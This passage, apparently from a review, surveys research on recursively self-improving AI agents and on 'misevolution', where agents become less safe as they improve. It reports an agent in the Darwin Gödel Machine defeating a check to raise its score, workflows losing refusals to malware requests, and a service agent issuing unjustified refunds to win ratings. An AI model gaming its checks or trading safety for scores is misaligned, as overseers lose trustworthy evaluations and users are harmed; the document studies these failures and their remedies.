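The gains also depend on the original harness. Most of these experiments began with little more than a shell, so a proposer could gain a lot by adding protections that engineers include as standard. In Xu's experiment, the three harnesses that improved ended up performing about as well as the engineers' harnesses.

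Wang and colleagues suggest that their method helped little on Terminal-Bench because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve. Yet in Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7% to 84.7% on 29 test tasks from the same version of the benchmark. Xu's original harness had no protection against endless commands or very long outputs, and its proposer was given 300 varied tasks instead of 45. Either difference could explain the larger gain, as could the different models.

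Extended reasoning may be another factor. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, and its test score didn't change. HarnessCompass used the same model without extended reasoning, and the evolved harness may have supplied checks that the model would otherwise have made on its own. Evolving the same harness with reasoning on and off could test this. If the experiment started from a harness built by engineers and used new tasks from unfamiliar projects, it would also show whether these methods can improve on what people already build.

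## Experiments in which the improving procedure is rewritten too

In most of the harness experiments, the procedure that proposed edits did not change between rounds. Other researchers let a system rewrite this procedure too, hoping that each round will make the next one more productive.

### What would count as evidence of recursion

As with Self-Harness, a rising score doesn't show that the improver itself is getting better, since an improver that never changes can also raise it. Gains can shrink even while the improver gets better, because the easy faults are usually fixed first and it may find less to fix.

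A fairer test gives the old improver and the new one the same starting agent, tasks, language model and budget. If the old improver raises the agent's score from 30% to 36% and the new one raises it from 30% to 42%, the earlier rewrites made the improver more productive. The budget has to limit money or computing time as well as the number of attempts. Otherwise, an improver that spends three times as long on each edit could look better only because of the extra time.

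Passing this test once would not mean that progress will accelerate, because acceleration requires the improver to get better faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### STOP

Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried the idea with language models in 2023, in a system called the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts with a short program, the improver, which takes another program and a function for scoring it. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve.

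STOP scores a new version of the improver by having it work on programs for other tasks and measuring how good those programs become. This is close to the test above, since an improver gets credit only for what it does to other programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a score doesn't always reflect the skills self-improvement requires. For example, an improver might be good at speeding up sorting routines but bad at rewriting an improver.

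### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this objection by working only on coding. Its agents solve coding tasks, and rewriting an agent is also a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting agents. It tests each change on a benchmark, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof.

The machine starts with one agent, a small Python program around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has a command line and a tool that can view or replace only whole files. Each of the 80 iterations has five steps:

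1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a problem statement and changes its own code accordingly.
4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

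An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but every agent in the archive has some chance. A simplified version of this rule divides the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children then gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30% and has none gets a weight of 30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen.

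Keeping weaker agents helped in the run on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent's ancestors included two, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. An acceptance rule like the one in Self-Harness would probably have rejected both.

#### Gains on the benchmarks

The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. This is a search score, because the agents read logs from the same tasks used to rank them, and the benchmark also has the faulty tests described earlier. Polyglot is a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for the search, the rate rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so the gain was about a third smaller than on the search tasks.

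Zhang and colleagues also moved the evolved agents to other benchmarks and models, without further changes:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

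The first row is the best evidence that the changes help with coding in general, because an agent evolved entirely on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot.

Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view a file by line number and to replace one string instead of the whole file. They also began to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

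#### Was the improvement recursive?

Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, so the editor stayed the same while the agents it edited could improve. This version's scores rose in the early iterations, then levelled off well before those of the full system. This is evidence of recursion, since the two versions differed in which agent did the editing. The evidence would be stronger if both versions had spent the same amount, because an evolved agent that makes several attempts at a task may also spend more on each edit.

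Another version kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. It also performed worse than the full system, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in model fees. Their agents could not alter the model's weights, the rules for the archive, the choice of parents, the evaluation, or the human-written instructions for turning failure logs into proposals. The procedure was therefore only partly open to change. A better agent could carry out a proposal more skilfully, but it could not change how the system produced proposals.

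*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system built on the same plan and run with newer models. It reached 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 68.3% on Polyglot, but the researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through each run. Some of the late gains must be due to the switch, and the final scores don't separate these from gains due to improvements in the system itself.

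Their own method, in which two parents share their logs and past changes, reached 71.0% and 88.3% with the same models and the same number of agents. It also repaired faults in an agent's harness in an average of 1.4 iterations, compared with 5 for the other system. The number of iterations a repair takes measures the ability to improve more directly than a benchmark score does.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

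The two dips in score along the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage suggest that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is based on this idea. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as choosing ancestors by the combined success of their descendants.

Its measure is called clade metaproductivity, after the biological term for an ancestor and everything descended from it. The estimate pools all the benchmark attempts by an agent and its descendants and takes the share that succeeded. Suppose each of these six agents attempts 50 tasks:

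| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the agent itself | 25 | 20 |
| Solved by its first child | 15 | 27 |
| Solved by its second child | 10 | 28 |
| Pooled success rate | 33% | 50% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which has a higher score than B and the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B's line, because A's changes to itself made things worse and B's made them better.

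This measure is a sensible way to decide where to search next, but it doesn't replace the test with equal budgets. B's good children may be the result of two lucky edits, and a line can also look productive because its first member had many easy faults to fix. The measure provides little information about a new agent, which has no descendants yet.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an overlap between the skills needed to solve tasks and those needed to rewrite code. But an agent that gets better at judging research papers doesn't get better at programming as a result. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a task agent and a meta agent into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. The archive and the choice of parents work much as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

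The system was not designed for coding, but its success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

The other two tasks were less like programming. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that tells a simulated four-legged robot during training how well it is doing. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations:

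| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Complete system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and an existing reviewing agent scored 0.630. In the robot task, a standard reward function scored 0.348, so the gain over existing work was small there too. The evolved agents still found something useful, since their reward functions nearly always made the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often left it standing as tall as it could.

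The comparison with a fixed meta agent is the most direct test of recursion. In at least three of the five runs, the version with the fixed meta agent never produced a reviewer that scored above zero on the test. Letting the system rewrite its own improver clearly mattered, but much of the difference may depend on whether a run ever solved the format problem. The scoring made this harder, because an agent that failed a short first check in one field got no credit for the remaining tasks in either field.

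The complete system was not significantly better than the one an engineer adapted by hand, but it did about as well without needing an engineer.

#### What the system wrote for itself

Some of the rewritten meta agents kept a record of scores across generations and of the conclusions they drew from them. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers. According to another, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next rewrite set explicit grounds for rejection.

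This loop from logged failure to new version is the same as in Janus Manager, except that the program had added the log itself. Such a record could plausibly help in any field, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether it did.

#### Does the learned procedure work in a new field?

The researchers transferred evolved agents from the runs on papers and robots to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not rewrite itself during the experiment. The researchers picked the best grader using a validation set and measured its gain over the starting grader on a separate test set. They also transferred the two parts separately to find out which one produced the benefit.

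| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to the test with equal budgets. The new and original meta agents started from the same task agent and had the same number of attempts, and the new one was far more productive. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test, so practice on papers and robots was not enough by itself.

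But the starting grader again scored zero because of its output format. A meta agent that had learned to check the format first would improve this grader a great deal, and perhaps a working grader much less. Zhang and colleagues started one run with a transferred meta agent and ProofAutoGrader, a good existing grader. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. To attribute that gain to the transferred meta agent, they would need to compare it with a run that used the original meta agent and the same starting grader.

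The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 iterations in which both systems could keep rewriting themselves, the one with transferred agents scored 0.640 and the one that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the earlier improvements had compounded, the gap should have widened. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

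The model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents did too. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that in early trials the system also rewrote that rule. The new rules beat random choice but not the rule people had designed.

### AIDE²

In July 2026, Weco AI, which develops a research agent called AIDE, announced a larger claim. The newsletter The Innermost Loop reported it as the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement (*Welcome to July 15, 2026*, 2026). AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) gives the level claimed as "Level-1". Srikanth and colleagues at Weco published the details in September.

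AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a given task, such as training a model to a better score, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The research agent sees only a public score for each task, while the outer loop keeps or rejects each rewrite based on private scores from separate data.

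In eight days, the outer agent made 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven of them. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The private scores are validation scores, since they were used to choose which rewrites to keep. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four other benchmarks, where it matched or beat the engineers' agent. One benchmark, on weather forecasting, was unlike anything in the selection tasks. An agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites helped with some kinds of work and not others.

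The first agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of attempts into every prompt. The final agent alternates between five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and reads a short summary instead of the history. If at least 15% of its attempts crash, it adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about one-fiftieth as long as the first agent's, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

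Two other changes show why an accepted rewrite is hard to interpret. A rule meant to avoid picking lucky solutions never changed which solution the agent picked. Another patch fixed a scoring script that used to crash on every test case if any one failed. The fix was useful, but it could raise the private score without making the agent a better researcher.

#### False speed-ups

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for gains that existed only in the measurement. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, and timed each kernel by itself. They then put the kernels into programs that train models, to see how much of the speedup remained.

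The original agent produced false speed-ups in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate was 39% for the halfway agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the engineers' agent. The drop from 55% to 32% is about nine combinations, so its exact size is uncertain. The Innermost Loop had given the July figures as 63% and 34%, which also show a drop. This is encouraging because none of the selection tasks involved kernels.

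#### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that is edited in the next round. By that definition, Janus Manager would be recursive if it repaired the same function twice. Throughout the eight-day run, the outer agent was the engineers' production agent, using Claude Opus 4.7. The run therefore shows that a fixed improver can find several useful changes in succession, but not that the improver got better.

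They tested that separately in what they call the ignition test. The halfway agent controlled the outer loop in three runs of 50 rewrites, and the engineers' agent controlled it in three more. All six runs started from the same research agent. Final scores averaged 0.780 for the halfway agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The halfway agent got near its final score after about 20 rewrites instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

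The test is also harder than it needs to be. It compares the evolved agent's skill as an improver with that of the agent that produced it, which was the result of two years of engineering. A comparison with its ancestor, the simple agent from the start of the run, would have shown whether the rewrites made it a better improver at all, and it may well have beaten that agent.

A clearer answer is hard to get because the experiments are expensive. Every rewrite needs a full evaluation on all the research tasks, and a fair comparison needs many runs of many rewrites. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a report by the University of Cambridge (2026), describes one way to make such searches cheaper. Freely available models carried out most of the search with guidance from stronger ones, which cut its cost about thirteenfold on a paper-reviewing task. Nicholas Lane, a co-author, called this a narrow result.

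### The laboratories' own figures

Companies that train language models now use them to write the software for the next ones, so a form of recursion may already be happening outside these experiments. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarises figures Anthropic published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

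Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the gain, because more code isn't the same as better code. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers must check Claude's code line by line, and quotes a researcher who does not count this as genuine recursive self-improvement. People still decide which part of the code to improve, and the models are not yet good enough at judging their own results.

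Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in 800 hours of combined running time. But people chose the problem, and one success doesn't show that it will speed up the next project.

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test the result thoroughly in the real world. That requirement is too strict for the narrower question here, since an improver can become more productive on the same hardware with the same model, but it may be right for a machine that builds its own successors without help.

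The most relevant measure for a company is how fast it develops better models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development attributable to AI. This is compatible with the share of code that Claude writes, because coding is only part of development. Suppose coding takes 40% of development time, and experiments, training runs and decisions take the other 60%. If coding becomes four times as fast, the whole process takes 70% as long as before, so the pace rises by 43%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 67%. The pace could therefore have risen considerably without doubling, but neither this finding nor the share of merged code shows whether each new model makes the next one easier to build.

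## What goes wrong without review, and what review catches

An agent can get better at its tasks while getting worse in ways its score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for such harmful changes in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents that write tools, adopt outside code, revise their workflow or learn from stored experience.

### Tools reused in the wrong place

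Each of 25 tests gave an agent two similar tasks. The first was harmless, and the agent could write a tool for it and store the tool for later. The second carried a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives into a folder, and later receive an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The figure of over 76% in the paper's introduction is for the worst model, GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 56%. A language model judged the outcomes, and people who judged the same 25 cases for two of the models largely agreed with it.

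In 34.5% of cases, the stored tool had a weakness. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check. Reviewing every new tool could therefore have prevented only about half of the unsafe outcomes.

This happens because a tool only has to solve the agent's current task. The harmless task didn't test how the tool handled danger, so success there was no evidence that it could. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

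Storing tools may not explain the whole 65.5%. A model that writes a careless tool for one task might have written equally careless code for the next task if it had started from scratch.

### Code from outside

Some agents also look for useful code on the internet and turn it into tools. Shao and colleagues tested this by adding malicious code to eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples. An agent, run with each of six models, then read each sample and decided whether to package it as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, but it refused only 27 samples (7.3%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one.

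Without a warning, the models generally treated the code as safe. Trying out the new tool would have helped little, because its advertised functions work and hidden code can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If the only test for accepting a tool were whether it does its job, nearly all of these samples would pass.

### A workflow that lost its refusals

AFlow searches for better workflows, which here are sequences of calls to a language model. Shao and colleagues started it with a workflow of a single step that answers a programming question, and let it revise that workflow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Accuracy on the validation set rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

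They then gave the original and the revised workflow 160 requests for malicious software. The original refused 36.3% of the requests and produced harmful code for 54.4%, while the revised workflow refused 5.6% and produced harmful code for 83.1%. Both workflows used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B.

The revised workflow, which looks harmless, asks the model for three separate answers, and a further step picks one. Shao and colleagues found that this step can pick a more detailed answer even when it is more harmful, such as a working malicious program over a mock-up that only prints messages.

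A short calculation shows how much damage such a step can do. Suppose that each answer is a refusal with a probability of 36.3%, that the three answers are independent, and that the last step takes any program over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three answers are refusals, which happens with a probability of

0.363³ = 0.048,

or 4.8%. This is close to the 5.6% they measured. Three answers to the same request are probably not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a workflow can lose most of its refusals without any step that favours harm. No HumanEval problem calls for a refusal, so the search paid no price for losing them.

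### Refunds for good ratings

Stored experience can change an agent's behaviour even if its code and workflow stay the same. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 conversations between customers and a service agent. The agent saved each conversation with the customer's rating and looked up similar ones when it answered. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test questions.

The agent's answers were stable until about round 60, when the share of unsafe answers rose suddenly. In the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The exact round means little, since this is one simulated history with few test questions. The suddenness matters for monitoring, because a single misleading success doesn't give the warning that a gradual trend would.

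The rating serves as a fitness function here, and it measures whether the customer is pleased, not whether the company owed the money. In another test, a customer asked only about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund.

A larger experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history in which a bad action had earned good ratings. Seven models gave unsafe responses in an average of 71.8% of cases with the history and in none without it. In one case, a patient reported a gunshot wound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the histories were written to make bad actions look successful, 71.8% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use.

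Experience can weaken an agent's caution even when it doesn't reward bad behaviour. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B drew general strategies from its attempts to repair software. Its success rate on 50 repair tasks rose from 46% to 60%, but its refusal rate on 160 malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that stored experience can push an agent towards acting when it should decline, because it mostly describes actions. The evidence for this explanation is individual cases in which a retrieved memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For instance, a memory of how to light something is harmless in itself but can be dangerous in a household.

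### Do newer models do better?

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats three of the designs with 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which now have successors too.

| Experiment | Models tested by Shao and colleagues | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reuse of a stored tool (25 cases) | 56% to 76% | 24% to 56% |
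| Malicious outside code accepted (371 samples) | 93% to 99.7% | 82% to 95% |
| Unsafe service responses with a misleading history (10 cases) | 80% to 100% | 90% to 100% in ten models, 0% in one |

The newer models reused tools more safely, averaging 43% unsafe outcomes instead of 65.5%, but the other two problems hardly changed. The exception in the last row is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in the 40 cases with misleading histories, including those from the other three fields. But it still reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious samples.

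Two details make the comparison less clear. Memory doesn't explain all of the harm in the sales cases, because 10 of the 11 models already gave unsafe responses 40% to 80% of the time without any history. In the newer study, the rate of unsafe tool reuse had to be zero before the agents began to store tools, because it counts only cases in which an agent reuses a stored tool. Both studies also used the same model as a judge, so a bias in its judgements would affect both.

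### Flaws that later sessions inherit

If someone tricks an ordinary agent, the effect ends with the session. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that this protection disappears once an agent can write to its own memory, tools or weights, because a stored flaw outlasts the session that produced it.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stored skills. In one example, a user tells a coding agent to set up a project so that its private settings are sent to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone in a new session asks only for the standard setup. This request is safe without the saved skill, but the agent follows the skill and sends the settings out again.

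The study tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods for turning past work into skills. In each of 25 trials, an agent worked through nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, updating its skills after every three tasks. It then got three harmless tasks in a new session that carried over only the skills.

All 21 combinations stored unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the harmful tasks.

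In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, three harmful tasks raised the rate of harm in the new session from 16% to 35%, and six more raised it only to 41%. Harmless work in the same update didn't remove the flaw, because the agent revised the useful parts of the skill but left the unsafe step in place.

The skills also made agents more useful. During the learning phase, agents completed more of the harmless tasks with stored skills than without them in 15 of the 21 combinations, but they also carried out more of the harmful ones in 17. A team that compared the methods by usefulness alone would have missed the problem.

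These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because half of the learning tasks were harmful and the researchers chose types of task that tend to leave reusable flaws. All of the agents also ran on one model, MiniMax M2.7. The experiment does show that a flaw can pass from one session to another through the skills alone, because the researchers wiped everything else between tasks.

### What a warning can do

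The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents to refuse outside code they found unsafe, to treat memories as references instead of rules, and to avoid harmful answers when choosing among several.

| What the warning covered | Measure | Before self-improvement | After it | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside code, Qwen3-235B | Malicious samples refused | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
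| Outside code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Malicious samples refused | – | 2.7% | 68.5% |
| The coding agent's memory | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The revised workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The large gains with outside code suggest that these two models could often recognise malicious code but didn't check for it until prompted. Even then, Qwen3-235B accepted about 115 of the 371 samples. The refusal rate on malicious samples also doesn't measure how many harmless projects the same warning would make an agent reject.

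The warnings for memory and workflow each restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The memory warning did not change the agent's success rate on the 50 repair tasks, which stayed at 60%. Shao and colleagues call the workflow warning a patch, because someone first had to find the step that caused the problem. A system that keeps revising its workflow may soon replace that step with another.

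A warning that works with one newer model, or against one danger, may not work with another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that a general reminder about the security of tools and outside code cut acceptance of malicious samples from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. The reminder also reduced Gemini's unsafe reuse of tools from 56% to 16%, but left Claude's at 40%.

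### Checks at storage and at reuse

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, argues that a change needs a safety check when the agent adopts it and again when the agent uses it. The tool experiment supports this, since nearly half of the unsafe outcomes involved a sound tool used in the wrong setting.

SafeEvolve, a method from Mao and colleagues, checks skills when an agent writes them and when it searches for them later. A language model rates each new skill's risk and marks any unsafe passages. Another step can delete or narrow those passages but can't add text, so the repair can't introduce new instructions. During a search, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries to preserve more of each skill's useful content.

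They compared this with two existing security add-ons for the OpenClaw platform. SecureClaw audits an agent's setup against fixed rules, and ClawKeeper adds safety instructions and a separate program that watches the agent. These are the results in the new session, averaged over two methods of writing skills:

| Remedy | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
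| SafeEvolve's controls, with information on usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve has the lowest rate of harm, but each setup was tested on only 150 tasks, and SafeEvolve had just one fewer harmful outcome than SecureClaw (six against seven). Agents completed 90 of the 150 tasks with SecureClaw and 61 with SafeEvolve, so on these figures SecureClaw's simple audit is the better choice.

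SafeEvolve kept usefulness within 0.4 points in the learning phase, but in the new session the agents' task completion rate was 12.7 points lower than without any remedy. The paper's summary gives the 0.4-point figure without limiting it to the learning phase.

The version in the second row surprisingly cut harm by more than half without any information about safety. Perhaps it discarded skills that were of little use, including many unsafe ones. If so, regularly pruning a library would make an agent both safer and more useful, although an unsafe skill that works well would remain.

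### Static analysis, protected tests and rollback

Static analysis examines code without running it, usually with a program that searches for known weaknesses. Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool this way before it enters the library, and having a language model check the tool again before each reuse. They didn't test either step. A scan could find many of the tools with built-in weaknesses, but it can't show that an agent will later use a sound tool on medical records.

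A safety check is also worth little if the system can tamper with it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes an agent that raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect. In earlier laboratory experiments, evolved programs had similarly satisfied a fitness function as written without doing what it was intended to reward. The usual precaution is to keep the tests, the correct answers and the logs where candidates can't change them. Many of the experiments described earlier do this, but none compared a protected evaluator with an unprotected one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

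Protecting the evaluator doesn't help with problems that the score doesn't measure. The service agent could not alter its customers' ratings, and AFlow could not alter the HumanEval tests, yet both got worse in ways those scores did not measure. Any reasonable acceptance rule that also tested the workflow on the 160 malicious requests would have rejected the revised version, which refused 9 of them, compared with 58 for the original.

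Shao and colleagues recommend such safety tests before any change goes live, though they haven't measured how much harm the tests would prevent. If the system runs the tests in every round, they become part of the validation set, and the system may learn to refuse those 160 requests and few others. The operators would then need new requests from time to time.

Staged release and rollback have even less evidence behind them. Amazon uses both for its warehouse agent, but it hasn't had to roll back a tool, so its experience doesn't show how well rollback limits damage. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every change and an earlier version known to be safe, but they didn't test these measures either.

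Rollback is harder for agents that learn from experience because later entries in memory can inherit errors from earlier ones. At round 60, deleting the conversation about the unreasonable refund would have been enough. By round 100, the agent had probably saved other conversations in which a refund earned a high rating, and it would have learned the same lesson from each. The operators would have to either restore the memory from before the first bad entry, losing everything useful the agent had learned since, or trace which entries came from which. SafeEvolve records the origin and revisions of every skill, which would make tracing easier.

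### When changes outnumber reviewers

None of these remedies prevents all harm, which is the main reason to have a person approve changes, though people can read only a limited amount of code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to review when the number of code changes rises quickly. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI tools to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

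By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The main estimate is that AI tools account for only part of this increase, raising a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

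| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

If the earlier shares apply to early 2025, the number of changes with written comments from a person rose by about two thirds, because their share fell from 39% to 21% while the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. Reviewers as a group were doing more work than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

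The quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measures don't capture outages, unnoticed defects, or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Misevolution would be easy to miss in the same way, because people won't undo a change that makes an agent refuse less often until they notice the effect.

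The study covers people using AI tools at one company that was unusually keen on them, not software that changes itself, but it shows what happened to human approval under pressure. The company kept up partly by letting automated reviewers take over some of the work, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Such an approval may follow a careful reading, but a doubled workload makes that less likely.

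### Should a person approve every change?

The best argument for human approval is that people can object to problems nobody thought to test for. A manager who saw that the service agent had learned to grant refunds in return for good ratings would reject the lesson, even though it had improved the agent's score. Developers altered eight of Janus Manager's 22 patches before accepting them, although every one of those patches had passed its tests. An automatic check can catch only the faults its designers foresaw, and a system that runs against the same check hundreds of times may produce a faulty change that passes.

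The workload can also be smaller than it seems, because people need to read only the candidates that pass the tests. Janus Manager's patches were spread over six months, and AIDE² accepted only seven of its 99 rewrites. One engineer could read either set carefully, whereas the developers in the study by He and colleagues each opened about 44 pull requests a month.

The case for automatic gates is strongest for agents that change all the time. The service agent added to its memory after every conversation, so requiring human approval would have meant 100 approvals for 100 conversations. The harmful entry recorded a satisfied customer, and a tired reviewer could easily have approved it. A person also normally looks at a change once, when the agent makes it, but an automatic check can run every time the agent uses a stored tool or skill. Waiting for approval also keeps a component with a known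 fault in service until someone has time to read the repair.

Supporters of automatic gates can also cite the experiment with skills, in which several automatic remedies reduced harm from 21% of tasks to between 4% and 8%. None of the studies described here measured how much of that harm human reviewers would have caught, so they don't compare the two approaches on the same changes. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still lists human oversight of safety-critical actions and improving a harness without breaking what already works as open problems.

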